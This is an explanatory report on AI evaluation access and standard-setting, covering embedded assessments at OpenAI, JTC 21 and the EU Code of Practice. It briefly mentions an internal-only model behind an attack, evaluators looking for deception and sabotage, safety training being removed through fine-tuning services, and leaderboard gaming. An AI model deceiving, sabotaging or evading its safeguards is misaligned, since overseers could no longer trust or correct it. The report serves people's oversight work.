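Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an agreement. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the team's work. The team can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will report the requests and refusals. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

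The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This is better than an informal understanding because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

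Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside assessment, which seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own use. The pilots may still lead to more, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

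Constantin reports that Anthropic will instead pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to evaluate the company. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government, and said it was paying because neither source existed yet. The sum should pay for a large team and long-term work, which the unpaid pilots at OpenAI lack. But Accenture would risk a great deal of income by publishing something Anthropic disliked.

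### When governments restrict access

Government orders can also override a company's promises. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as Lambert and Xu noted that month. Under such an order, a Canadian at an American university would lose access regardless of her skill or good faith, even if her American colleagues kept theirs. A company's safe harbour could not help her, because the government would be excluding her.

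This was presumably the suspension of Anthropic's Fable model that Dong and colleagues mention. It didn't shut outsiders out permanently, and by late 2026 researchers were testing newer Fable models, including in the robot-arm experiment. But even a short ban can spoil a study that has to compare the same model over several months, and nobody planning such a study in June could have known how long the ban would last.

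### Depth, breadth and independence

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of systems, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Their experiments suggest that the best choice depends on what evaluators are trying to find out. Access to a model's internals helped a lot in catching a developer that cheats, but very little in measuring whether a system treats two groups differently. It would make sense for embedded teams to look for deception and sabotage, while many more outsiders test public products for bias, bad advice and weak safeguards.

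Outsiders have a good record of finding flaws in released models. Longpre and colleagues list examples, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages and ways to remove safety training through the companies' own fine-tuning services. A team of six inside a company is unlikely to speak enough languages to find all the safeguards that fail in this way, however much access it has.

Including many independent researchers is also cheap by comparison. Anthropic pays Accenture at least $200 million a year, enough to fund about 250 teams like the three-person group with a budget of $798,000. A safe harbour costs a company very little beyond the staff who review accounts and appeals. A company that spends heavily on one evaluator therefore can't cite cost as its reason for reserving the right to suspend all the others.

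Companies have a better argument for keeping deep access narrow. Each additional person with access to unreleased models or their weights is another possible leak, and a company can't recall stolen weights any more than it can recall publicly released ones. But access can stay narrow even if someone other than the company chooses who gets it. An outside body could keep a list of vetted researchers, choose a team from it for each assessment, and let the company object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest. That body could pay the researchers from a pooled fund, which would also deal with the problem Anthropic acknowledged.

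For now, people who aren't backed by a well-known organisation have little chance of joining an embedded team. They can test closed products from the outside, often without firm protection, but they need open-weight models for most work on a model's internals. The choice of questions also matters. If the investigators at OpenAI had been able to add an eighth question, about how training had produced the agents' behaviour, their report would have been more useful to anyone writing rules to prevent another breach.

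## How do independent researchers get a say in formal AI standards?

A researcher with good access to a model can find a fault in it, but other people usually decide whether the rules reflect her finding. In the European Union, many of those people sit on technical committees. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves most of the details to harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards get a legal "presumption of conformity" with the requirements.

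JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has worked on these standards since 2021. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Before the AI Act, harmonised standards mostly dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. JTC 21 must also consider fundamental rights, which raises questions such as how much bias a system may show. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that legislators or judges normally answer such questions.

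### From request to official publication

The European Commission starts the process by sending CEN and CENELEC a formal request. The table lists the steps that follow, based mainly on the account the Commission gave the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

| Stage | Who decides | How an outsider can take part | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Through one of four organisations that the Commission consults | Individuals have no formal role |
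| Joining the committee | National standards bodies | Join a national AI committee and ask for a place in JTC 21 | Fees, and the need for a national body to join |
| Drafting | Working groups, by consensus | Propose text, comment, ask the group to reconsider | Time, travel and confidentiality |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, by vote | Comment through a national body | The text is nearly finished |
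| Formal vote | National bodies | Help to decide a national body's position | Only members of the national committee can do this |
| Assessment and publication | Commission | No formal route | Officials do the review internally |
| Objection after publication | Commission | Persuade a government or the European Parliament to object | Outsiders can't object themselves |

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has been through almost all of this. It covers the procedures a company needs to keep its AI systems within the law. The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023. Some people wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, and an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for this. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's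 processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. It also addresses risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights, and the Commission eventually ruled it unsuitable.

JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead, and the draft failed its first vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that when the public enquiry closed in January 2026, too few national bodies had voted in favour, and their countries had too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The working group set aside five days in March for a meeting in London, which would have allowed about two minutes per comment. The editor therefore proposed an answer to each one beforehand, and the group planned to discuss only those that someone asked it to reconsider.

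The standard later passed. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Companies could then rely on the standard for the presumption of conformity, almost three and a half years after the first request.

The failed vote suggests the public enquiry is more than a formality. The vote doesn't show whether independent researchers changed the text, because the committee's working documents are confidential. A researcher who believes her experiment led to a particular clause would have trouble proving it.

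Commission officials also influence the drafts, although they have no vote and don't write the text. Seven of them follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The committee now sends drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry, so a researcher without a seat on the committee has some reason to send her evidence to those officials too.

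### What a seat costs

An individual can take part in JTC 21 only through the standards body of her own country. She joins that body, usually for a fee, and asks for a place on its AI committee, which can then nominate her to a European working group. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes this route as open to any interested person or organisation. But a researcher in Kenya has no European national body to join, while a multinational can join one in each European country where it has a branch.

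The fee is probably the smallest cost. One day a week of a researcher's time would come to about $40,000 a year, a fifth of the salary and benefits assumed in the earlier budget. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels too. They can join some meetings online, which saves money but not time. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, while some of the other participants had worked in standardisation for twenty years.

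The timetable can also be difficult for volunteers. The editor of a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight sent out answers to comments in December 2025. Anyone who disagreed had until 4 January to ask the group to reconsider, and the group reviewed these requests on 7 and 9 January. A company's standards specialist could respond in time as part of her job, but an academic with exams to mark might have missed the deadline.

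Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with open research. CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to be shared outside the participating organisations, and experts assign the two bodies the right to exploit their contributions. An expert can still use her own contribution elsewhere if this doesn't interfere with the use of the shared text. She could probably publish an experiment showing that a measure of bias misses some kinds of discrimination, but not the draft clause that relies on the measure. The Marin project, which discusses its experiments in public, could not discuss a draft standard in the same way.

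The code of conduct also restricts naming other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding people to reveal anyone's identity or affiliation, but the wording the Commission gives is narrower. It applies when people use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows them to name someone who has agreed. Even so, an expert from a non-profit thought the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee, and such a misunderstanding may silence people as much as a strict rule would.

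The public enquiry avoids much of this, since people can comment without joining a working group. A research project can also become a liaison, which lets it work with the committee without going through a national body. COBALT, an EU-funded project on certifying cybersecurity, had gained this status by February 2026. Liaison status may be practical for a well-funded research group, though probably not for an individual.

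### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory and JTC 21 have both tried to count who takes part in the committee, and got different results. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described as involved, either by themselves or by others. JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent a questionnaire to members and observers.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
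|---|---|---|
| Date | By January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | 146, out of 195 eligible |
| Companies and consultancies | 78 (55%), including 24 consultants | Less than half |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 (16%) | Part of the majority |
| Civil society | 13 (9%) | Part of the majority |
| Others | 29 (20%) | Public authorities and independents, also part of the majority |

Much of the difference may come from how each count treats consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with companies because they don't have to declare who pays them, but a self-employed consultant may well have chosen "independent" in the questionnaire. Some consultants could not plausibly call themselves independent, since Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee. But if only seven of the 24 consultants were counted outside industry, industry would lose its majority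 in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, with 71 people against 72. This assumes that none of the 29 "others" belongs with industry.

Each method could also miss some kinds of people. Corporate Europe Observatory's search would have missed anyone who doesn't mention the committee online. The group says there is no reason to expect a bias, but consultants may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their standards work. Forty-nine people didn't reply to the questionnaire. If the majority among those who did was as narrow as 74 to 72, industry would have had more people overall as long as at least 26 of the 49 worked for companies or consultancies. According to the newsletter, the responses may not be representative.

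The committee may also have changed between the two counts. In January 2025 the Commission accepted, without official figures, that industry was still the majority. A year later it cited the questionnaire in reply to the claim that industry dominates JTC 21.

Neither count directly measures independence, because both include professors with research funding from AI companies as academics. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because some people write drafts while others only receive the emails. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Publishing each expert's employer would make such cases easier to spot and settle most of the argument over the counts.

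### Who votes

The people in the working groups don't approve the standards. National bodies do, after their own AI committees have agreed on a position. Civil society is a very small minority in the national committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine:

- In France, more than half the members came from industry, 18% were academics or researchers, and 4% came from civil society.
- In the United Kingdom, which still takes part through its national body, over half of the 89 members came from industry and about a fifth were academics. Only two came from civil society.
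- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. More branches of the electronics company Philips took part than civil society organisations.

Large companies can also repeat the same argument in several countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has taken part in standard-setting, said that in their place he would send his best people to Germany and France and then "echo everywhere". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so they can't simply vote as their employer wants, but they can influence that position beforehand and choose how firmly to argue for it.

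Few members of the national committees do much of the work. An officer of one committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work properly and at most five wrote standards. If that is typical, one independent researcher who reads the drafts and attends regularly could have far more influence than her share of the membership suggests. For someone with one day a week, a national committee may be a better use of that time than a European working group, because the national committee decides how to vote.

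### What public money buys

Some groups can't afford to take part in standard-setting, so Regulation 1025/2012, the main law on European standardisation, provides for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They are called "Annex III organisations" after the part of the regulation that sets out the criteria, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III on high-risk uses of AI. The four organisations can take part in European committees but can't vote. The table gives their average annual EU grants and the Commission's description of their work in JTC 21.

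| Organisation | Whom it represents | Grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
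| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group and works on several standards |

The total is about €4.2 million a year, but it covers all the organisations' standards work, from household appliances to machinery, so it doesn't show how much the EU spends on participation in AI standards. ETUC has the smallest grant, and its representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that collecting members' feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job. A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that EU funding mostly covers the organisations' costs. The funding could cover their current work and still be too little for the work they would like to do.

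Besides paying for attendance, the money has given SBS some power over several of the most important AI standards, because SBS leads working groups and a group's leader can judge when it has reached consensus. But small firms are part of industry too, and many of them sell AI. Their interests sometimes match those of independent researchers, for example when both want documents that people can follow without a large legal department. Their interests may differ if researchers want tests that small firms can't afford.

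ETUC and SBS also started the Inclusiveness task group in January 2023. ETUC has chaired it since then, and someone from ANEC recently became co-chair. The group meets every month, ran the 2025 questionnaire, and produces the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. The newsletter is probably the best free guide to what JTC 21 is doing. The group also proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive, but only people with a login to the platform where it posted them can read them.

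None of the four organisations represents researchers. A scientist who studies bias in hiring software can work with ETUC, and one who studies chatbots' advice to customers can work with ANEC, but someone who has found a general fault in how people measure a model's accuracy has no obvious organisation to approach. A researcher who does work through one of these organisations might also have to argue for its policy when her evidence goes against it.

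StandICT.eu offers a more direct route, with EU-funded fellowships for individual experts who work on standards for digital technology. Fellows don't need an Annex III organisation to employ them. The Commission has also used grants to recruit experts from universities, small firms and civil society. It says more experts in law and fundamental rights have joined the AI work than the work on other product safety rules, but it doesn't say how many came through StandICT or what they changed. Someone with access to the working documents could find out what fellows changed by comparing their comments with the finished standards. A fellowship would need to be long or renewable to support someone through a process like the one for EN 18286.

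Some researchers and campaigners take part outside the Annex III system. The Commission names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants. Several civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. This is their assessment of their own work, but people who can't vote can still influence a group that works by consensus, because a well-argued objection takes time to answer.

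### Industry's case for its large role

The Commission defends the role of companies on practical grounds. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of them are in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. Following a standard is voluntary, so one that no company could follow would protect nobody, because companies would look for another way to show that they complied with the law.

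Companies that sell in many countries also want the same rules everywhere, so they don't have to test and document a product separately for each one. Common rules can lower prices and help smaller exporters. Even Giorgi, who is critical of the process, accepted that leaving technical details to standards has some advantages, since laws would be more complex if they had to cover everything.

The Commission also rejected applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21. Those rules require members of its expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under the same requirement, companies that sell AI systems could not join standards committees, which would lose much of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban people with interests, but the committees could still require them to disclose those interests. Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted consultants to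 name their clients, which would not exclude anyone.

Industry's case is strongest on questions such as which events a system should log, because the engineers who run it know which logs would help after an accident and which would only take up storage. The case is weaker when a committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies know what it costs to reduce a risk, but job applicants and patients bear the remaining risk, and the companies' expertise doesn't entitle them to decide on those people's behalf.

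Independent researchers can also supply some of the technical knowledge that the Commission says it needs from industry. People who have trained models, planted faults in them and compared ways of finding the faults know much about what a test can show. Open models let them learn this without working for a developer. Writing several of the drafts requires this knowledge, including those on bias, data quality, and accuracy and robustness. Support for open research could therefore weaken one of the main causes of industry's dominance, provided some of the money also pays researchers to attend meetings.

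### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission should hold JTC 21 to transparency rules like those for its own expert groups, so that the public could see experts' affiliations, consultants' interests, minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She put questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

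Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice were central to the dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, partly because the Commission requests, monitors and checks them. *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024) arose after the Commission refused to give two non-profits copies of several harmonised standards, including standards on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards.

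The 2024 ruling matters to researchers because standards bodies usually sell their standards. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Now that the reference to EN 18286 is in the Official Journal, anyone who wants to check whether the standard would catch a known fault should be able to read it without paying. However, this access comes only after the committee has finished the text.

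The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because they have no legal effect. It also says releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026, Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Both sides can therefore claim that the law supports them, at least until someone challenges a refusal in court.

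It isn't entirely clear what information the Commission can see about JTC 21's meetings and experts. In August 2025 the department responsible told Corporate Europe Observatory that it didn't receive agendas and minutes directly, and held no documents showing experts' affiliations. But at least five of its officials can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its minutes. The Commission says this platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. If so, officials monitoring the committee for undue influence may not know which company an expert works for unless the expert tells them.

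Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, carried out a meaningful review before approving standards, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office's news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gave this call for transparency more prominence than the finding of no maladministration.

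The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her authority. But the inquiry produced the most detailed public account of how the committee works, including the grants and the questionnaire results. Independent researchers can use that information even though the complaint failed.

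### Faster drafting and a revised law

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC were under pressure to finish. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the Commission had stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards". In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to deliver the main ones by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two important changes:

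- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for information and final comments.
- If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

Both changes make it harder for newcomers to influence the first version. A researcher who wasn't already active couldn't join the small group, and her comments during a successful enquiry might have no effect for years. Companies would meanwhile build their products and procedures around the first version, making later changes more expensive. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the Annex III organisations and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

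A reasonable argument for setting standards quickly is that, without them, companies have to work out the law for themselves, which is easiest for those with large legal departments. The AI Act was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A researcher who wants to improve the standards might now do best to collect evidence on how the first versions work in practice, for use when they are revised.

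The revision of Regulation 1025/2012 could bring more lasting changes. The Commission's June 2025 evaluation found that Annex III organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, how the standards bodies run themselves, and a shortage of skilled people. They also have trouble contributing to international standards. The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, calls for adequate funding, easier public access to standards and clearer governance of technical committees in its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

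The EESC also insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. A seat on a standards committee isn't always the best way to protect people. If a question belongs in law or in negotiations between employers and unions, a standards committee is the wrong place to answer it, even with independent researchers as members.

The most useful change for researchers would probably be a fifth funded category for independent technical experts who publicly disclose their employers and funders. This would cost little compared with the existing grants. Giving these experts a vote would be harder to justify, because they don't represent a country or a group that could replace them. A better compromise might be to give them the right to publish a reasoned objection alongside a draft. The Commission and the public could then see unresolved technical problems,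 but a few researchers couldn't block a standard.

### International and American standards

International standards affect European ones, but civil society has less access to the international committees. SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. An American or Kenyan researcher who can't join JTC 21 may be able to join SC 42 through her country's standards body, but the EU's Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42.

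When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, the committee's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The only figures that Corporate Europe Observatory found on ISO participants were from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half of them, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. Those figures are too old to be good evidence about AI, but people who had worked in both committees said that SC 42 was less diverse than JTC 21.

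European committees often start from international texts. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined the standards under development in JTC 21, the European AI committee, more than a third closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. SC 42, the ISO/IEC counterpart, led the work for both committees on the draft about how AI systems should log events. If the Commission approves that standard, it could help companies meet the AI Act's record-keeping rules. A European campaigner who joined only JTC 21 would then have missed much of the discussion about a standard with legal effect in Europe.

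The Commission can still reject an international standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC may adopt that standard for voluntary use, but not as a way to comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources also said that ISO/IEC standards often contain recommendations where the Act needs firm requirements. It would therefore help an independent researcher with limited time to check early whether an international draft is likely to become a European standard. SC 42 plans standards on testing language models and on using statistics to assess how robust neural networks are, and these might benefit from her experience whether or not Europe adopts them.

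The United States combines private committees with government guidance. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, represents the country at ISO. Its rules for the American committees it accredits generally don't allow one category of interests to hold a majority. The EU requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different groups take part, but it sets no such limit for JTC 21. The effect of an American-style limit there would depend on how consultants were classified, and the two counts of JTC 21 classify them differently.

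Government guidance is easier for outsiders to read and comment on. NIST publishes its AI guidance for free and invites comments on many drafts. Researchers don't have to join anything or keep the drafts secret. But if NIST offers a text to an international committee, as it planned to do with its draft on testing AI, they would have to join the American delegation to keep following it.

A newer American process may give outsiders a smaller role. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, about two months after the announcement. Two months is far too short for a process like the one behind EN 18286, and leaves little time even for a NIST-style request for comments. Because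 the commitments are voluntary, the usual legal duty to consult the public on new regulations probably doesn't apply. If the White House and the six companies write the standards on their own, independent researchers will have no formal way to comment before the auditors start using them.

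## How does open research influence rules without a seat on a standards committee?

Researchers who can't join a standards committee can influence AI rules in at least four ways. They can build a tool that so many people use that it becomes an informal standard, comment on a rule that officials draft publicly, sit on an expert panel, or help write a definition that governments later adopt.

| Route | Case | What outsiders did | Who had the final say |
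|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | EleutherAI's evaluation harness | Decided the default settings, often by copying model developers | EleutherAI, though users can change the settings |
| Open drafting | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Nearly all commented; 13 experts wrote the text | The Commission and member states, then the companies that chose whether to sign |
| Expert panels | EU and UN scientific panels | Supply evidence | The Commission; UN member states |
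| Public definition | Open Source AI Definition | Supplied evidence and commented | The Open Source Initiative's board |

### A testing tool that became a habit

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how the tester asks the questions. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. Another labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tried both on a set of science questions. Switching from answer text to letters raised Mixtral 8x7B's score from 57% to 81% but lowered Falcon 7B's from 40% to 26%, about what guessing would give. When a regulator compares two companies' published scores, the difference may come from how each company asked the questions.

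In EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, each test has a short file that sets out which questions to use, how to word the prompt and how to turn the model's output into an answer. Anyone who knows which file and which version of the software a researcher used can run the same test. According to Biderman and colleagues, who include the tool's main developers, naming the file and version has become a "de facto" standard for reporting results.

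Dozens of organisations, including Nvidia, Cohere and BigScience, use EleutherAI's evaluation harness internally, according to its download page, *lm-eval*. Nvidia also offers the harness to customers, with more than 60 tests, as its *LM Harness Evaluation Type* shows. The developers of Salamandra, a family of models for languages including those of Spain, used it for their main automatic evaluation, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). A public ranking of models for Portuguese also runs on it. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes that ranking, credits Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with helping to make the harness a common choice. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, according to the software company Future AGI, but people kept using the harness.

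None of these users is a regulator, and governments' own testers recommend other tools. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the EU, published advice for third-party evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its examples of evaluation software are Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Much of the advice matches what Biderman and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, such as recording the exact version of the code and reporting the uncertainty in a score. This is weak evidence of influence, since statisticians and software engineers have given similar advice for decades.

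Princeton University's research left a clearer trail. NIST drafted guidance on automated tests and gave the public 60 days, until 31 March 2026, to email comments, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. On the last day, Princeton researchers submitted their findings on how reliably AI agents work (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). The network's July document builds on NIST's draft and refers people who test agents to a paper that appears to report the same research, so the findings had reached official guidance by July, though only as recommended reading. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments it received, so other contributions will be hard to trace unless their senders post them online, as the Princeton group did.

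EleutherAI has more power over the harness itself, because it chooses the default version of each test. Biderman and colleagues explain how they choose:

1. If the people who train models broadly agree on a procedure, use it.
2. If not, use the official version of the test, provided it is clear.
3. If there isn't one, use whatever the people who evaluate models agree on.
4. If they don't agree either, pick one of the common versions, preferably one from a paper about training a model.

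Model developers therefore come before the people who test models. Biderman and colleagues found developers harder to persuade. Many don't let outsiders run their models, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to copy the developer's method. Developers also have early access to new models and "substantial social and political power". An independent group maintains this informal standard, but companies' habits determine much of its content.

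A popular default can also distort research. Some people fine-tuned their models to match the separators that particular versions of the harness put between parts of a prompt, which could raise their leaderboard scores without making the models more capable. The harness hasn't ended disagreement about methods. A month after Biderman and colleagues published their paper, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OLMES*, a proposal from Ai2, that the field had no common standard setup, and they offered one that fixes the details of each test. Both groups can be right, because the harness gives people a common way to run and report a test but lets them change how it asks the questions.

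### Open drafting: the EU Code of Practice

Until harmonised standards are available, companies that make general-purpose AI models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that uses neither a code nor a standard must prove its compliance to the European Commission in another way.

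Outsiders found it much easier to join the drafting than JTC 21. They applied through an online survey by 25 August 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the participants as model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Nearly 400 organisations took part, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl.

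Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that 13 experts drafted the code. The Commission's AI Office had appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and independent experts could apply for these posts. Everyone else could only comment, at the meetings or in writing. They had little time to do so. The chairs published the first draft on Thursday, 14 November 2024, and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday. For the third draft, people had 19 days to send written comments.

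Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Only a little over 30 of the almost 400 organisations were reportedly invited, and nearly half of those were American companies, fifteen in all. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. It had promised the other participants minutes of the workshops, but people involved told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received any.

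In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. A representative of the free-expression group Article 19 said that people could react to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft. She said officials told the participants at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

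Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The chairs made several important changes between the second draft (December 2024) and the third (March 2025). The table is based on Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison.

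| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which providers of the most advanced models must assess | A risk to consider if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities |
| Copyright in datasets from others | Providers carry out "copyright due diligence" | Providers make reasonable efforts to get adequate information |
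| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

In confidential papers to governments, Google and Microsoft had used identical words to request the change on discrimination. The chairs may have had other reasons to make it, but a request followed by the requested change is stronger evidence of influence than most lobbying provides. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the final version of the code, so it can't show whether later comments reversed any of these changes.

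A clause that resulted from independent researchers' work is harder to find. One candidate is in the final Code's safety and security chapter. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat it). Biderman and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2024. But the independent experts who drafted the Code probably knew these principles already and may have included them without outside comment.

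The companies' strongest advantage was that they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures, so the drafters had to offer enough to get them to sign. Independent researchers could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but some of those who stayed feared that leaving would only weaken the Code.

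The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code just before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that helps apply the Code consistently. Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who studied the EU's rules, call large technology companies "co-stewards" of AI governance. CircleID points out that this is an interpretation and that the AI Office still enforces the law.

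### Expert panels

A few researchers can have a formal role on an advisory panel without having to negotiate every clause. The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the EU's AI Office on general-purpose models. The Commission chooses the members, who must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. These conditions are much stricter than those for JTC 21, whose experts may work for the companies they write standards for. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, each with a renewable two-year term.

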